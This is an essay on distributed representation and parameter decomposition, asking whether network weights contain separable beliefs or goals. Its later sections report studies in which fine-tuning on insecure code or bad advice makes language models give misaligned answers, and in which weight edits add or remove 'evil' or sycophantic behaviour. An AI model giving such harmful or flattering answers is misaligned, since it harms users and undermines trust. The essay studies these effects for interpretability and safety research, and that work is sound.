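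The lack of shared weights is also a smaller problem than it seems, because we can make useful generalizations about things with different causal bases, such as fragile objects or the original and rotated versions of the five-feature network.

### Van Gelder on superposed storage

LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarizes the philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1991 attempt to say more exactly what it means for a network to store information in distributed form. He proposed a definition based on superposition, in which the same resources represent two different items. These resources can be units, with different items stored as different patterns of activity, or weights, with one set of weights storing many associations. Some researchers call a representation distributed if it uses many units, but van Gelder thought this definition was too weak because a traditional theory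 can also say that a mental image extends over many neurons.

In his earlier dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), van Gelder describes a single point in the space of representations as standing for many contents at once. The weight vector of Network A is such a point. Under this description, the vector can also be a sum of parts.

Superposition in this sense comes in degrees, and it depends on what we count as a resource. Two items that share all their individual weights may still share no directions in parameter space.

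Interpretability researchers now use the word more narrowly. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a site where Anthropic's researchers publish, distinguishes composition from superposition within the older notion of distributed representation. In composition, a network represents something by combining features that can vary independently, much as Network A's input combines codes for an animal and one of its attributes. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as the five-feature network does. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition, for example when features lie at exact right angles to one another but not along the neurons.

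Superposition in the newer sense always involves the kind of sharing van Gelder describes, because five features in two dimensions have to share those dimensions. But items can share every weight without being in superposition in this sense, and then they don't have to interfere with one another.

### A shared matrix with an idle part

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, reject the step from shared storage to shared activity. On their reading, Ramsey and colleagues assume that if the units and connections that store one item are active, then every other item stored in them is active too. Forster and Saidel present a network as a counterexample. We can see why the assumption fails in an even simpler case, a matrix that stores two associations:

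```
3   1     2  2     1  −1
4  −2  =  1  1  +  3  −3
```

M is the matrix on the left, and P and Q are the two pieces on the right. M maps the input (1, 1) to (4, 2) and the input (1, −1) to (2, 6). Every entry of M is the sum of a nonzero number from P and a nonzero number from Q, so all four weights help to store both associations. All four are also used on both inputs.

On the input (1, 1), Q returns (0, 0), so we can remove any fraction of Q without changing the output, but removing P makes the output (0, 0). On (1, −1), the roles are reversed. P can therefore be active while Q is idle, even though no single weight belongs to only one of them. If these are the only two inputs, this is the only way to split M into two pieces that are each idle on a different input.

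A defender of the original argument can reply that only the weights of such a model are distributed and only the pieces are discrete, so nothing in it is both. This is true of the example if "distributed" means that the pieces overlap. But the third premise is about weights, and each piece is spread over all of them. Everyday psychology doesn't require a belief to have its own connections.

The example also helps with two objections that Ramsey and colleagues discuss. One is that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when Network A processes that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, whereas a pattern of activity disappears when the input changes. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even though you rarely think about it.

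Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like a second proposal, that the belief is a disposition to produce the pattern. A disposition lasts even when it isn't active, just as sugar is soluble even when dry. But Ramsey and colleagues answer that in a distributed network, the state that produces one pattern is functionally inseparable from the state that produces another, so the dispositions lack separate causal bases. In M they do have separate bases. Q is always present in the weights, like a stored belief, but it contributes to the output only on some inputs.

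### Higher levels of description

Another reply is that Ramsey and colleagues look for beliefs at the wrong level. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky compared the relation between network models and traditional models of the mind to that between quantum and classical mechanics. The newer theory is deeper and more accurate, but the older one is still a good approximation in many cases. Ramsey and colleagues answer that a better comparison is caloric, the nonexistent fluid once used to explain heat, because they think networks contain nothing like beliefs. Their answer depends on the step that Forster and Saidel dispute.

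The philosopher Andy Clark looked for the higher level in patterns of activity across hidden units. These patterns can fall into meaningful groups even if individual weights have no meaning, and networks with different weights can group their inputs in similar ways. This helps explain what those who believe that dogs have fur might have in common. It is less helpful in Clouseau's case, because we cannot tell from a similarity between patterns which stored belief produced his conclusion.

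*Superpositional connectionism*, Clark's later reply to another critic, argues that superposed storage has its effects mainly during learning, especially when a network goes on to learn new tasks. This fits the contrast between A and B. A network may have to adjust many weights to learn one proposition and still have parts that are separately active after training. Being easy to add and being separately active are different properties, although the argument treats both as signs of modularity.

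### Whether everyday psychology requires parts

One can also reject the second premise. Bogdan argues that everyday psychology is a social practice for gathering and sharing information about other people, and is not committed to any particular design of the mind. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary picture of medium-sized objects either, but we don't conclude that there are no tables or chairs. Stich himself later raised a doubt about what the premise refers to, arguing with Ravenscroft in *What is folk psychology?* (1994) that the term "folk psychology" is ambiguous in an important way.

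These replies are strongest against the idea that each belief must be a separate object in the head. The example of Alice is harder to dismiss, because people care which reason someone acted on and usually consider the question meaningful even when both reasons were available. But the two cases could really differ without each desire having a separate place, because the same weights could contribute differently on each occasion.

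William Lycan was willing to give up much of what we ordinarily say about beliefs without concluding that beliefs do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues object that the same reasoning would let us claim that phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, exists and was oxygen all along. Experiments on weights will not settle how much a theory can get wrong and still refer to something real.

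### The step that parameter decomposition tests

Parameter decomposition bears on the step from the third premise, "every weight is involved", to the fourth statement, "no part is separately active". If a network's weights are a sum of parts, each inactive on most inputs, then that network is a counterexample to the step, no matter how many weights the parts share. The method does not show whether everyday psychology requires separable states or whether human memory resembles an artificial network.

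Ramsey and colleagues foresaw this kind of discovery. A computer may scatter the pieces of a sentence across its memory, so that a casual inspection won't reveal where the sentence is, but someone who knew the system could erase that sentence alone. They concede that their argument "would be seriously undermined" if their networks had a hidden coding of this kind, but they say critics must show that such a coding is likely and not merely possible.

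Network A itself would probably resist being split into one part per proposition. Each of its inputs is a code for an animal followed by a code for an attribute, so for any part P of the first weight matrix,

P(dogs have fur) = P(dogs have paws) + P(cats have fur) − P(cats have paws).

If the part has no effect on the three propositions on the right, it has no effect on the one on the left. The same holds for every proposition in the training set, because the 16 inputs span only six dimensions and each is a combination of others. A later step could hide a part's effect, as the ReLU did in the five-feature network, but the smooth functions common in networks of that period would not hide it completely.

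So Ramsey and colleagues may be right that Network A has no separate part for each proposition, but their choice of input code contributes to this. The code for "fur" is the sum of the codes for "fins" and "gills", so the first layer can't treat the three independently. A decomposition might instead find parts for the animals or for code digits that several attributes share. One could retrain the network with an independent code for each proposition and see whether separate parts appear, although the network would then have no basis for generalizing from dogs to cats.

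### Evidence from language models

The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter language model is better evidence against the step, because nobody designed the model's inputs to keep the parts separate. A rank-one subcomponent normally has nonzero entries almost everywhere in its matrix, so thousands of subcomponents overlap in the same weights. But Bushnaq and colleagues found that, at an average position in a text, only 1.2 percent of the live subcomponents in the first layer and 2.6 percent in the last were important. If these figures are roughly right, subcomponents can share weights and still be active separately much of the time.

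These results depend on the decomposition, which reproduces the model imperfectly and is not robust to strong adversaries. The method also searches for parts that are idle most of the time. It could have failed to find them, so its success is some evidence that such parts exist, but a network might also have operations that do not divide in this way. In a discussion of the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that the method would have trouble separating many circuits that are all in use at every position, or circuits that are always in use together. A belief that affects nearly everything someone does would be hard to separate for the same reason.

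As in the five-feature network, a part can be idle because it receives no input or because a later step hides its effect. Alice's wish to send e-mail could be idle because she doesn't think of it, or because she thinks of it but acts for another reason. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to check a subcomponent's activation as well as its importance.

Most of the subcomponents found so far are not candidates for beliefs. A subcomponent that helps the model attend to the preceding token can be described separately, but it doesn't represent anything as true. The second premise requires states that have meanings and can combine with other beliefs to produce new conclusions, such as the belief that the hotel is closed.

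Christensen and Smith come closer by editing facts about athletes in GPT-2 small. The edit for Kobe Bryant worked best when they suppressed one direction for his first name and another for his last, so even this one fact did not depend on a single direction. The edit for Tiger Woods affected only the step from athlete to sport, so it suppressed something narrower than the belief that he plays golf, which a person could also use to get from the sport to the athlete. They also cite earlier work that found researchers can change a fact by editing a place where the network does not store it.

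Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when brain damage destroys one ability and spares another. According to LibreTexts, Martha Farah produced such selective losses in networks with distributed storage and concluded that they do not prove the lost ability had its own part. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone later removed hidden units one at a time from a network trained on a logic problem, and found that removing units with more localized roles caused more severe and specific losses. A selective loss is therefore some evidence of a separate part, and stronger evidence when researchers have also worked out what the part does.

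A closer test of the argument would imitate Clouseau's case. Researchers could teach a model two facts, each sufficient for the same conclusion, and look for the parts that store them. They would then need prompts on which the model draws the conclusion from one fact while the part for the other contributes nothing. They would have to measure what each part contributes while the model is intact, because the unused fact could act as a backup if they removed the part that stores the other.

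## Judging whether components could be the basis of a goal

Ramsey and colleagues thought their argument against separable beliefs applied equally to desires, and a goal is a kind of desire. The weights behind a goal are harder to find than those behind a closing bracket. Closing a bracket is one response to one sort of situation, and the model doesn't compensate if something lowers the bracket's probability. An agent with a goal acts differently in different situations and tries something else when an action fails, so its actions may have nothing in common except the outcome they tend to bring about.

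Suppose developers train a network to run a greenhouse by rewarding it when the temperature is close to 20 °C. On a cold night, the network switches on the heater. If the heater is broken, it closes the vents and writes to a repair firm. If the thermometer is stuck at 5 °C, the network keeps heating the greenhouse even when it is already too hot. This is still evidence that its goal is to keep the greenhouse near 20 °C, because heating would have been right if the reading had been correct. A goal produces acts only in combination with beliefs, so the weights behind the network's beliefs also help to produce those acts.

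We must also assume the agent's instructions never mention a temperature. If they told it to aim for 20 °C, that target would come from the text it reads, and the weights would underlie only its tendency to follow instructions.

### What it takes to have a goal

On a dispositional account, having a goal means tending to act in certain ways. Robert Stalnaker held that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests that a principle like this is plausibly part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. He is willing to say that even a thermostat has a goal, in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. But a thermostat has only one way to reach its goal, so if someone disconnects the boiler, it keeps closing the same switch.

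This account requires the weights to contain a basis for the whole range of acts, but it doesn't require any particular arrangement of that basis. It also affects whether we can call a component a goal. *Doxastic Dispositions* (Paterson, 2018) defends a dispositional account of belief against functionalism, which holds that a belief is whatever state plays a certain causal role. If we extend the two views to goals, a functionalist could say that a component is the agent's goal. Paterson argues that a disposition is not identical to its causal basis even in a single object, so on his view a component could only underlie the goal.

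Jerry Fodor defended a representational account, on which wanting something requires an internal representation of it that plays the role of a desire rather than, for example, a belief. The weights must then produce a representation of the outcome and use it as a target. Finding the representation is not enough, because, as Chalmers points out, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, he notes that a representation of a war could be a belief that it has started or a goal of starting it. In the greenhouse, a representation of 20 °C could be the target or a memory of yesterday's temperature.

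A variable that we can read off a network's activations might play no role in its computations. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Lee Sharkey, one of the developers of parameter decomposition, discusses a network that recognizes cats. An observer may be able to tell each cat's pose from the activations, but if the network's computations treat all cats alike, the network uses only the variable "cat".

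On Daniel Dennett's interpretationist account, a system has a goal if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as having that goal and suitable beliefs. The weights only have to produce the behavior, so no decomposition could show that a system lacks a goal in this sense, though one might help us find situations where the predictions would fail.

Interpretationists disagree about what evidence an interpreter should use to work out someone's beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson's interpreter uses only behavior, whereas David Lewis imagines starting from all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers proposes following Lewis's approach for AI systems, using their weights, activations and surroundings. His ideal is a running log of a system's attitudes, with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess". The log could also name the mechanism responsible for each attitude.

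### Four possible findings about the greenhouse

To find the mechanism behind the greenhouse agent's goal, researchers could prune its components separately for each act and compare the sets that remain. They might find a single component that is important whenever the agent acts to control the temperature, but not when it does the gardener's bookkeeping. Ablating that component would stop the agent from heating the greenhouse, closing the vents and writing to the repair firm.

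This would be the simplest result, but a component that reads the thermometer could produce it too. To tell a goal from a belief, the researchers could ask the agent what the temperature is. If ablating the component makes the answer wrong, the component at least partly reads the thermometer. They could also edit the component. If the component encodes the goal, the edit should make the agent bring about a different temperature while still reporting the actual one correctly.

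The researchers might instead find a cluster of components, in which one detects that the greenhouse is too cold, another weighs the cold against the price of fuel, and a third keeps track of an unfinished repair. Prior and her co-authors allow a basis to be a complex of properties, so a cluster can qualify, but its components have to work together. Being active at the same time isn't enough. If the fuel company sends its invoices on cold days, a component for invoices will often be active alongside the others, but ablating it wouldn't change how the agent controls the temperature.

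Another possibility is general planning machinery, which the agent also uses for the gardener's errands, with a small part that sets its target. In a simple version, the machinery predicts the temperature T(a) that would follow from each action a, and picks the action with the highest

score(a) = −|T(a) − T*|,

where T* is the target, 20.

| Action | Predicted temperature, heater working | Predicted temperature, heater broken |
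| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch on the heater | 21 | 14 |
| Close the vents | 17 | 17 |
| Do nothing | 14 | 14 |
| Open the vents wider | 11 | 11 |

The agent switches the heater on if it works, because 21 is only one degree from the target, and closes the vents if the heater is broken. If we change only the target, to 12, the agent opens the vents wider. A single number, the target, therefore explains why the agent warms the greenhouse instead of cooling it.

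Ablation would be a misleading test here, because multiplying the target by 0 makes the agent aim for 0 °C and open the vents, rather than leaving it without a goal. The target's importance also depends on the situation. If we multiply the target by a mask m, the agent's choice stays the same for any m above 0.95 when the heater works, and for any m above about 0.78 when it is broken.

Finally, the network might have a separate component for each act and make no comparison with 20. One component switches on a working heater when it is cold, and another closes the vents when it is cold and the heater is broken. In both situations in the table, this network behaves the same as the planner. But suppose the gardener installs a thermal blanket that the agent can unroll, which would bring the greenhouse to 19 °C. With the heater broken, the planner will unroll the blanket, provided it can predict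 the effect. The network with separate components will still close the vents.

On Fodor's account, only the planner has the goal, because nothing in the network of habits represents 20 °C as a target. Stalnaker's account suggests that the habits amount to the goal only in the range of situations they cover. On Dennett's, the habits might count as a goal if they cover nearly everything the agent meets, and the basis of the goal would then be the whole collection of habits. Someone who holds any of these views can still predict what each network will do about the blanket, which is mostly what a developer needs to know.

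Finding different components for each act could also be an artefact of the decomposition. The AI-generated notes to the interview with Sharkey suggest that a function such as deception may depend on many different input directions, and that parameter decomposition might isolate it as one function where sparse dictionaries would not. But a rank-one subcomponent reads only one direction, so it can be the single part behind deception only if earlier layers have combined the various cues into one signal. Otherwise the decomposition will list several subcomponents, and researchers will have to notice that they all produce the same output.

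### A small adapter with broad effects

No one appears to have published a parameter decomposition of an agent, of a policy trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), or of a model deliberately trained to have an objective. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model that only predicts text. The nearest evidence is that small changes to a language model's weights can alter its behavior on many topics at once.

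Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on code with unmentioned security flaws also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two follow-up papers from 2025, both by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues. In one, they produced the effect with a single rank-one adapter, which has the same form as one of VPD's subcomponents. In the other, they reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful data come to represent misalignment in similar ways.

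In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested how the effect depends on rank. They trained adapters for the language model Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then asked each version of the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code and collected 800 answers. Another language model judged whether each answer was coherent and whether it was misaligned.

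| Rank of the adapter | Answers both coherent and misaligned | Coherent answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

The smallest adapter had the broadest effect. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights instead, only 0.3 percent of answers were misaligned. They suggest that a rank-one adapter has too little capacity to learn a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training takes the easier course of strengthening a "persona" that the model already has. They identify this persona with a direction in the activations, calculated as the average activation over misaligned answers minus the average over aligned ones. Given one answer of each kind, this direction already ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time in the base model, before it was trained to follow instructions.

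If this is right, the adapter resembles the greenhouse agent's target more than a complete mechanism, because a small change redirects existing machinery. But no single misalignment component seems to underlie every case. Drake and Eberstadt found persona directions for four kinds of harmful training data. After they corrected for directions that all activations tend to share, the cosines between the persona directions ranged from 0.03 to 0.27.

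They also fine-tuned all the weights on bad medical advice, which made about 21 percent of answers misaligned. Removing the model's own persona direction from its activations reduced the share to about 10 percent. Removing a random direction, or the persona direction learned from code, did not have this effect. When they kept only part of the weight change, the share of misaligned answers rose steadily with the rank they kept. A broad change in behavior may therefore have a low-rank source in one model and a high-rank source in another.

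The effect also depends on details of the model and the data. Drake and Eberstadt found no peak at rank one in models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Rao and colleagues did produce misalignment with one rank-one adapter in a 14-billion-parameter model, using risky financial advice. They then alternated between risky and safe advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it did not return when they went back to risky advice. But the safe answers had been much longer than the risky ones, and once the lengths were similar, they could misalign the model again. Sudden turns in the adapter's direction during training did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior, so watching the adapter's weights would not have revealed when the behavior changed.

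None of these experiments shows that the models have a goal. The models answer each question once, and the experiments don't test whether a model tries another way of reaching a possible goal when the first is blocked. A model may answer that it wants to destroy humanity but do nothing towards it when it has the tools to act.

Drake and Eberstadt saw something like persistence during training. When they pushed a 7-billion-parameter model's activations away from the persona direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 percent, apparently because training overcompensated for the push. This shows that the training procedure counteracted the push, but not that the trained model would do so.

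### Adding and subtracting weight differences

Another way to change a model's behavior is to add or subtract the difference between two sets of weights. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, while a random change of weights had little effect. Fierro and Roger (2025) developed a version that takes the difference between two fine-tuned models, one trained to show a trait and the other to show its opposite.

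Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, compared both methods with one of their own that needs no fine-tuning. For each matrix they edit, they construct the rank-one matrix

s kᵀ,

where s is the difference between the average activations in answers that show a trait and in answers that don't, scaled to length 1. The vector k combines the directions that the original matrix reads, with signs chosen so that typical inputs push the output towards s. They applied the methods to Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, and had another model score how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100. For subtraction, they used prompts that encourage evil answers. The table also gives the edited models' accuracy on school mathematics problems.

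| Weights | Evil score after adding | Mathematics after adding | Evil score after subtracting | Mathematics after subtracting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no edit | 0 | 77% | 95 | 77% |
| Change from fine-tuning | 96 | 60% | 9 | 76% |
| Fierro and Roger's difference | 91 | 74% | 2 | 77% |
| Rank-one edit without fine-tuning | 63 | 76% | 0.5 | 77% |

The last row matters most for parameter decomposition. Perin and colleagues built the matrix s kᵀ from activations rather than finding it among the model's weights, and adding it still made the model's answers much more evil. As with the emoticon edit, this doesn't show that the matrix was part of the original network.

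An edit that removes a trait also isn't necessarily specific to that trait. Perin and colleagues made similar edits for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. In Qwen 2.5, subtracting the hallucination edit lowered the evil score from 70 to 0.02, while subtracting the evil edit lowered it to 0.17. The hallucination edit may have disrupted something that both traits need, such as a tendency to play the part that the prompt describes, so this result isn't good evidence that the edit is the basis of the model's evil answers.

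Part of the problem is that the weight changes for different traits overlap. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) split each change into a sum of two parts. One part writes along directions that the other changes in their collection also use, and the other part is unique to the trait. Subtracting the whole change for toxicity from a language model lowered its scores on general knowledge and reasoning. Subtracting only the unique part made the model 47 percent less toxic on one benchmark while preserving those scores. But which part counts as unique depends on the other changes in the collection, so adding another task could alter the result.

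Overlap also makes it risky to combine edits. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the combined effect of several weight changes can differ from what their separate effects would suggest. For example, when Perin and colleagues subtracted the fine-tuning change for hallucination from Llama, its hallucination score fell to 26. When they also subtracted the changes for evil and for sycophancy (flattering the user), the score was 45, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 33 percent.

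### What makes the difference and what does the work

If two models differ only by a rank-one adapter, and only the model with the adapter gives misaligned answers, then the adapter explains why their answers differ. That doesn't make the adapter the whole basis of the misaligned answers, because a basis has to be sufficient for the response once the stimulus occurs, and the adapter produces nothing by itself. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, a rank-one adapter has 10,000 numbers, while the matrix has 25 million. Those 10,000 numbers don't contain the grammar and the knowledge of medicine or finance that go into harmful advice.

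An experiment by Drake and Eberstadt illustrates how much the effect of adding a direction to a model's activations depends on the rest of the network's weights. Adding a persona direction to the base model's activations mainly produced incoherent text. The same kind of addition to an instruction-trained model, which shared only its original training with the model the direction came from, produced coherent misaligned answers about 2.8 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions.

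Likewise, in the greenhouse, the target of 20 determines whether the agent warms or cools, but most of the computation goes into the predictions. Which of these we should mention depends on the question. The target is enough to explain why this agent warms the greenhouse when an otherwise identical one cools it, but explaining what in this agent brings about the warming requires both the target and the planning machinery.

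A small change can also make a difference by removing an obstacle. Unwrapping a glass packed in foam helps explain why the next knock breaks it, but the basis of its fragility was already in the glass. Similarly, since the persona direction was in the model before fine-tuning, an adapter might have worked by weakening whatever kept it in check. But Drake and Eberstadt found that the changes made by their rank-32 adapters lay along the persona direction about 3.7 times as much as random changes of the same size would, which suggests that the adapter activates the persona directly. The adapter would then be part of the basis in the modified model, but it would act more like a constant knock than like the bonds in the glass.

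Methods based on a fine-tuning difference need a second set of weights to subtract. If a goal developed during a model's original training, there may be no comparable model without it. Parameter decomposition needs only one set of weights, which makes it attractive for finding the weights that underlie such a goal.

Researchers could test whether decomposition can find weights that affect an agent's goal by training a small agent, adding a rank-one adapter that changes its target, and merging the adapter into the weights. Someone who doesn't know what the adapter was would then decompose the merged weights. If one component reads and writes nearly the same directions as the adapter, and is important wherever the new target affects the agent's choice, the method can find at least this kind of goal-changing component. If no component matches the adapter, we should doubt a negative result from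 an agent whose goal nobody knows.

### Goals in unfamiliar situations

VPD learns its importance values from a large sample of ordinary data, but a goal matters most in situations the agent has not met before, where habits no longer help. A component needed only when the heater fails may almost never be important in the data. If the heater fails at one step in ten million, such a component will not count as alive, even if it is fully important on that step.

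Researchers can run ablations on any input, whether or not it resembles the data. For example, they can simulate a broken heater, remove components and watch what the agent does, without relying on the predicted importance values. The components and the remainder add up to the network's weights on every input, so whatever drives the behavior in the new situation must be among them. Researchers would have to adapt the pruning procedure, though, because it is limited to components that the importance network has already marked as important.

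The reply only partly succeeds, because the data also affect how the method divides the weights. The weights that matter when the heater fails may end up in the remainder or be scattered among components that serve other purposes. Adding simulated breakdowns to the data and repeating the decomposition would help. But researchers can't simulate situations they haven't thought of, and an undesirable goal might affect behavior only in those situations.

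### Goals that are always at work

Parameter decomposition is biased toward components that are important on few inputs, but an agent might pursue its goal all the time. This may not be a problem, because a goal can be present without being important on a given input. For example, while the greenhouse is at 20 °C and the agent is adding up invoices, ablating the target temperature doesn't change the invoices. The method can also find components that are nearly always important, as VPD did with two in attention layers.

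A goal that affects nearly every act is harder to judge, because the frequency penalty might split its component into several. Ten components that are each important 100 times, in ten different kinds of situation, together have about two thirds of the penalty of one component that is important 1,000 times. The decomposition could then make a single goal look like a set of separate habits.

Whether such a split can pass the ablation tests depends on what the component reads. If it reads a different signal in each kind of situation, the split is possible, and whether there is one component or ten is partly a matter of convention. But if it always reads the gap between the current temperature and 20 °C, a piece that reads this gap on cold nights will also read it on windy afternoons, because the gap lies along the same direction in both cases. The ten pieces would all be active together, and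 ablating nine of them would change the output. So the penalty is least likely to split a component that reads the same signal in every situation, which is the kind that would be the best evidence for a single goal.

Researchers could also miss a goal that is always active for a simpler reason. The target in the planner's formula is a constant, and networks often store constants in their biases. If the target of 20 were stored there, APD would not separate it from the other constants, because Braun and colleagues did not decompose the biases. Researchers looking for a goal should therefore also edit the biases and check whether the agent starts to aim for something else.

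### Labels that come from behavior

Someone has to label each component of a decomposition, for example as "the goal of keeping the greenhouse warm", after looking at the inputs on which it is important and at what changes when it is removed. This looks circular, because we would be inferring the goal from the agent's behavior and then offering the labeled component as independent evidence of the goal.

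Chalmers describes a similar difficulty with sparse dictionaries. In a version of Anthropic's model Claude, researchers found a feature that is active when the model flatters someone, and labeled it "sycophancy". But a person can flatter others without having any concept of flattery. The feature might correspond to a tendency, to the concept or to an explicit goal of being sycophantic, and the examples of when it is active don't show which. Chalmers finds no evidence in published work that sparse dictionaries encode goals as such. Training a classifier to detect goals in the activations doesn't solve the problem either, because that requires already knowing which goals the system has.

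The circularity is less serious than it looks. Similarly, we identify the bonds that make a glass fragile by finding which ones are responsible when it breaks, and those bonds exist whether or not anyone has labeled them. We can also use a label taken from past behavior to predict new behavior. If a component sets a target of 20 °C, editing it to 12 °C should make the agent open the vents, postpone its fuel order and leave the broken heater alone, even if none of these actions was used to choose the label. Editing a component that merely accompanies heating would not have all these effects.

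The content of a goal is harder to determine. If the gardener has always liked the greenhouse at 20 °C, the agent may be aiming for 20 °C or for whatever temperature the gardener likes, and both goals would have led to the same behavior throughout training. Researchers could try to distinguish them by having the gardener ask for 15 °C, or by checking whether the component reads any information about the gardener.

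Sometimes, though, no test of the weights alone could determine which goal they underlie. Many philosophers hold that what a mental state is about depends partly on the surroundings of whoever has it, and Chalmers notes that the same probably applies to AI systems. If a copy of the network were installed in a field, with a moisture sensor replacing the thermometer and a pump replacing the heater, the same weights would keep the soil at 20 percent moisture. They would still be the basis of a tendency to bring a reading to 20, but whether the goal concerns temperature or moisture would depend on what the sensor measures.
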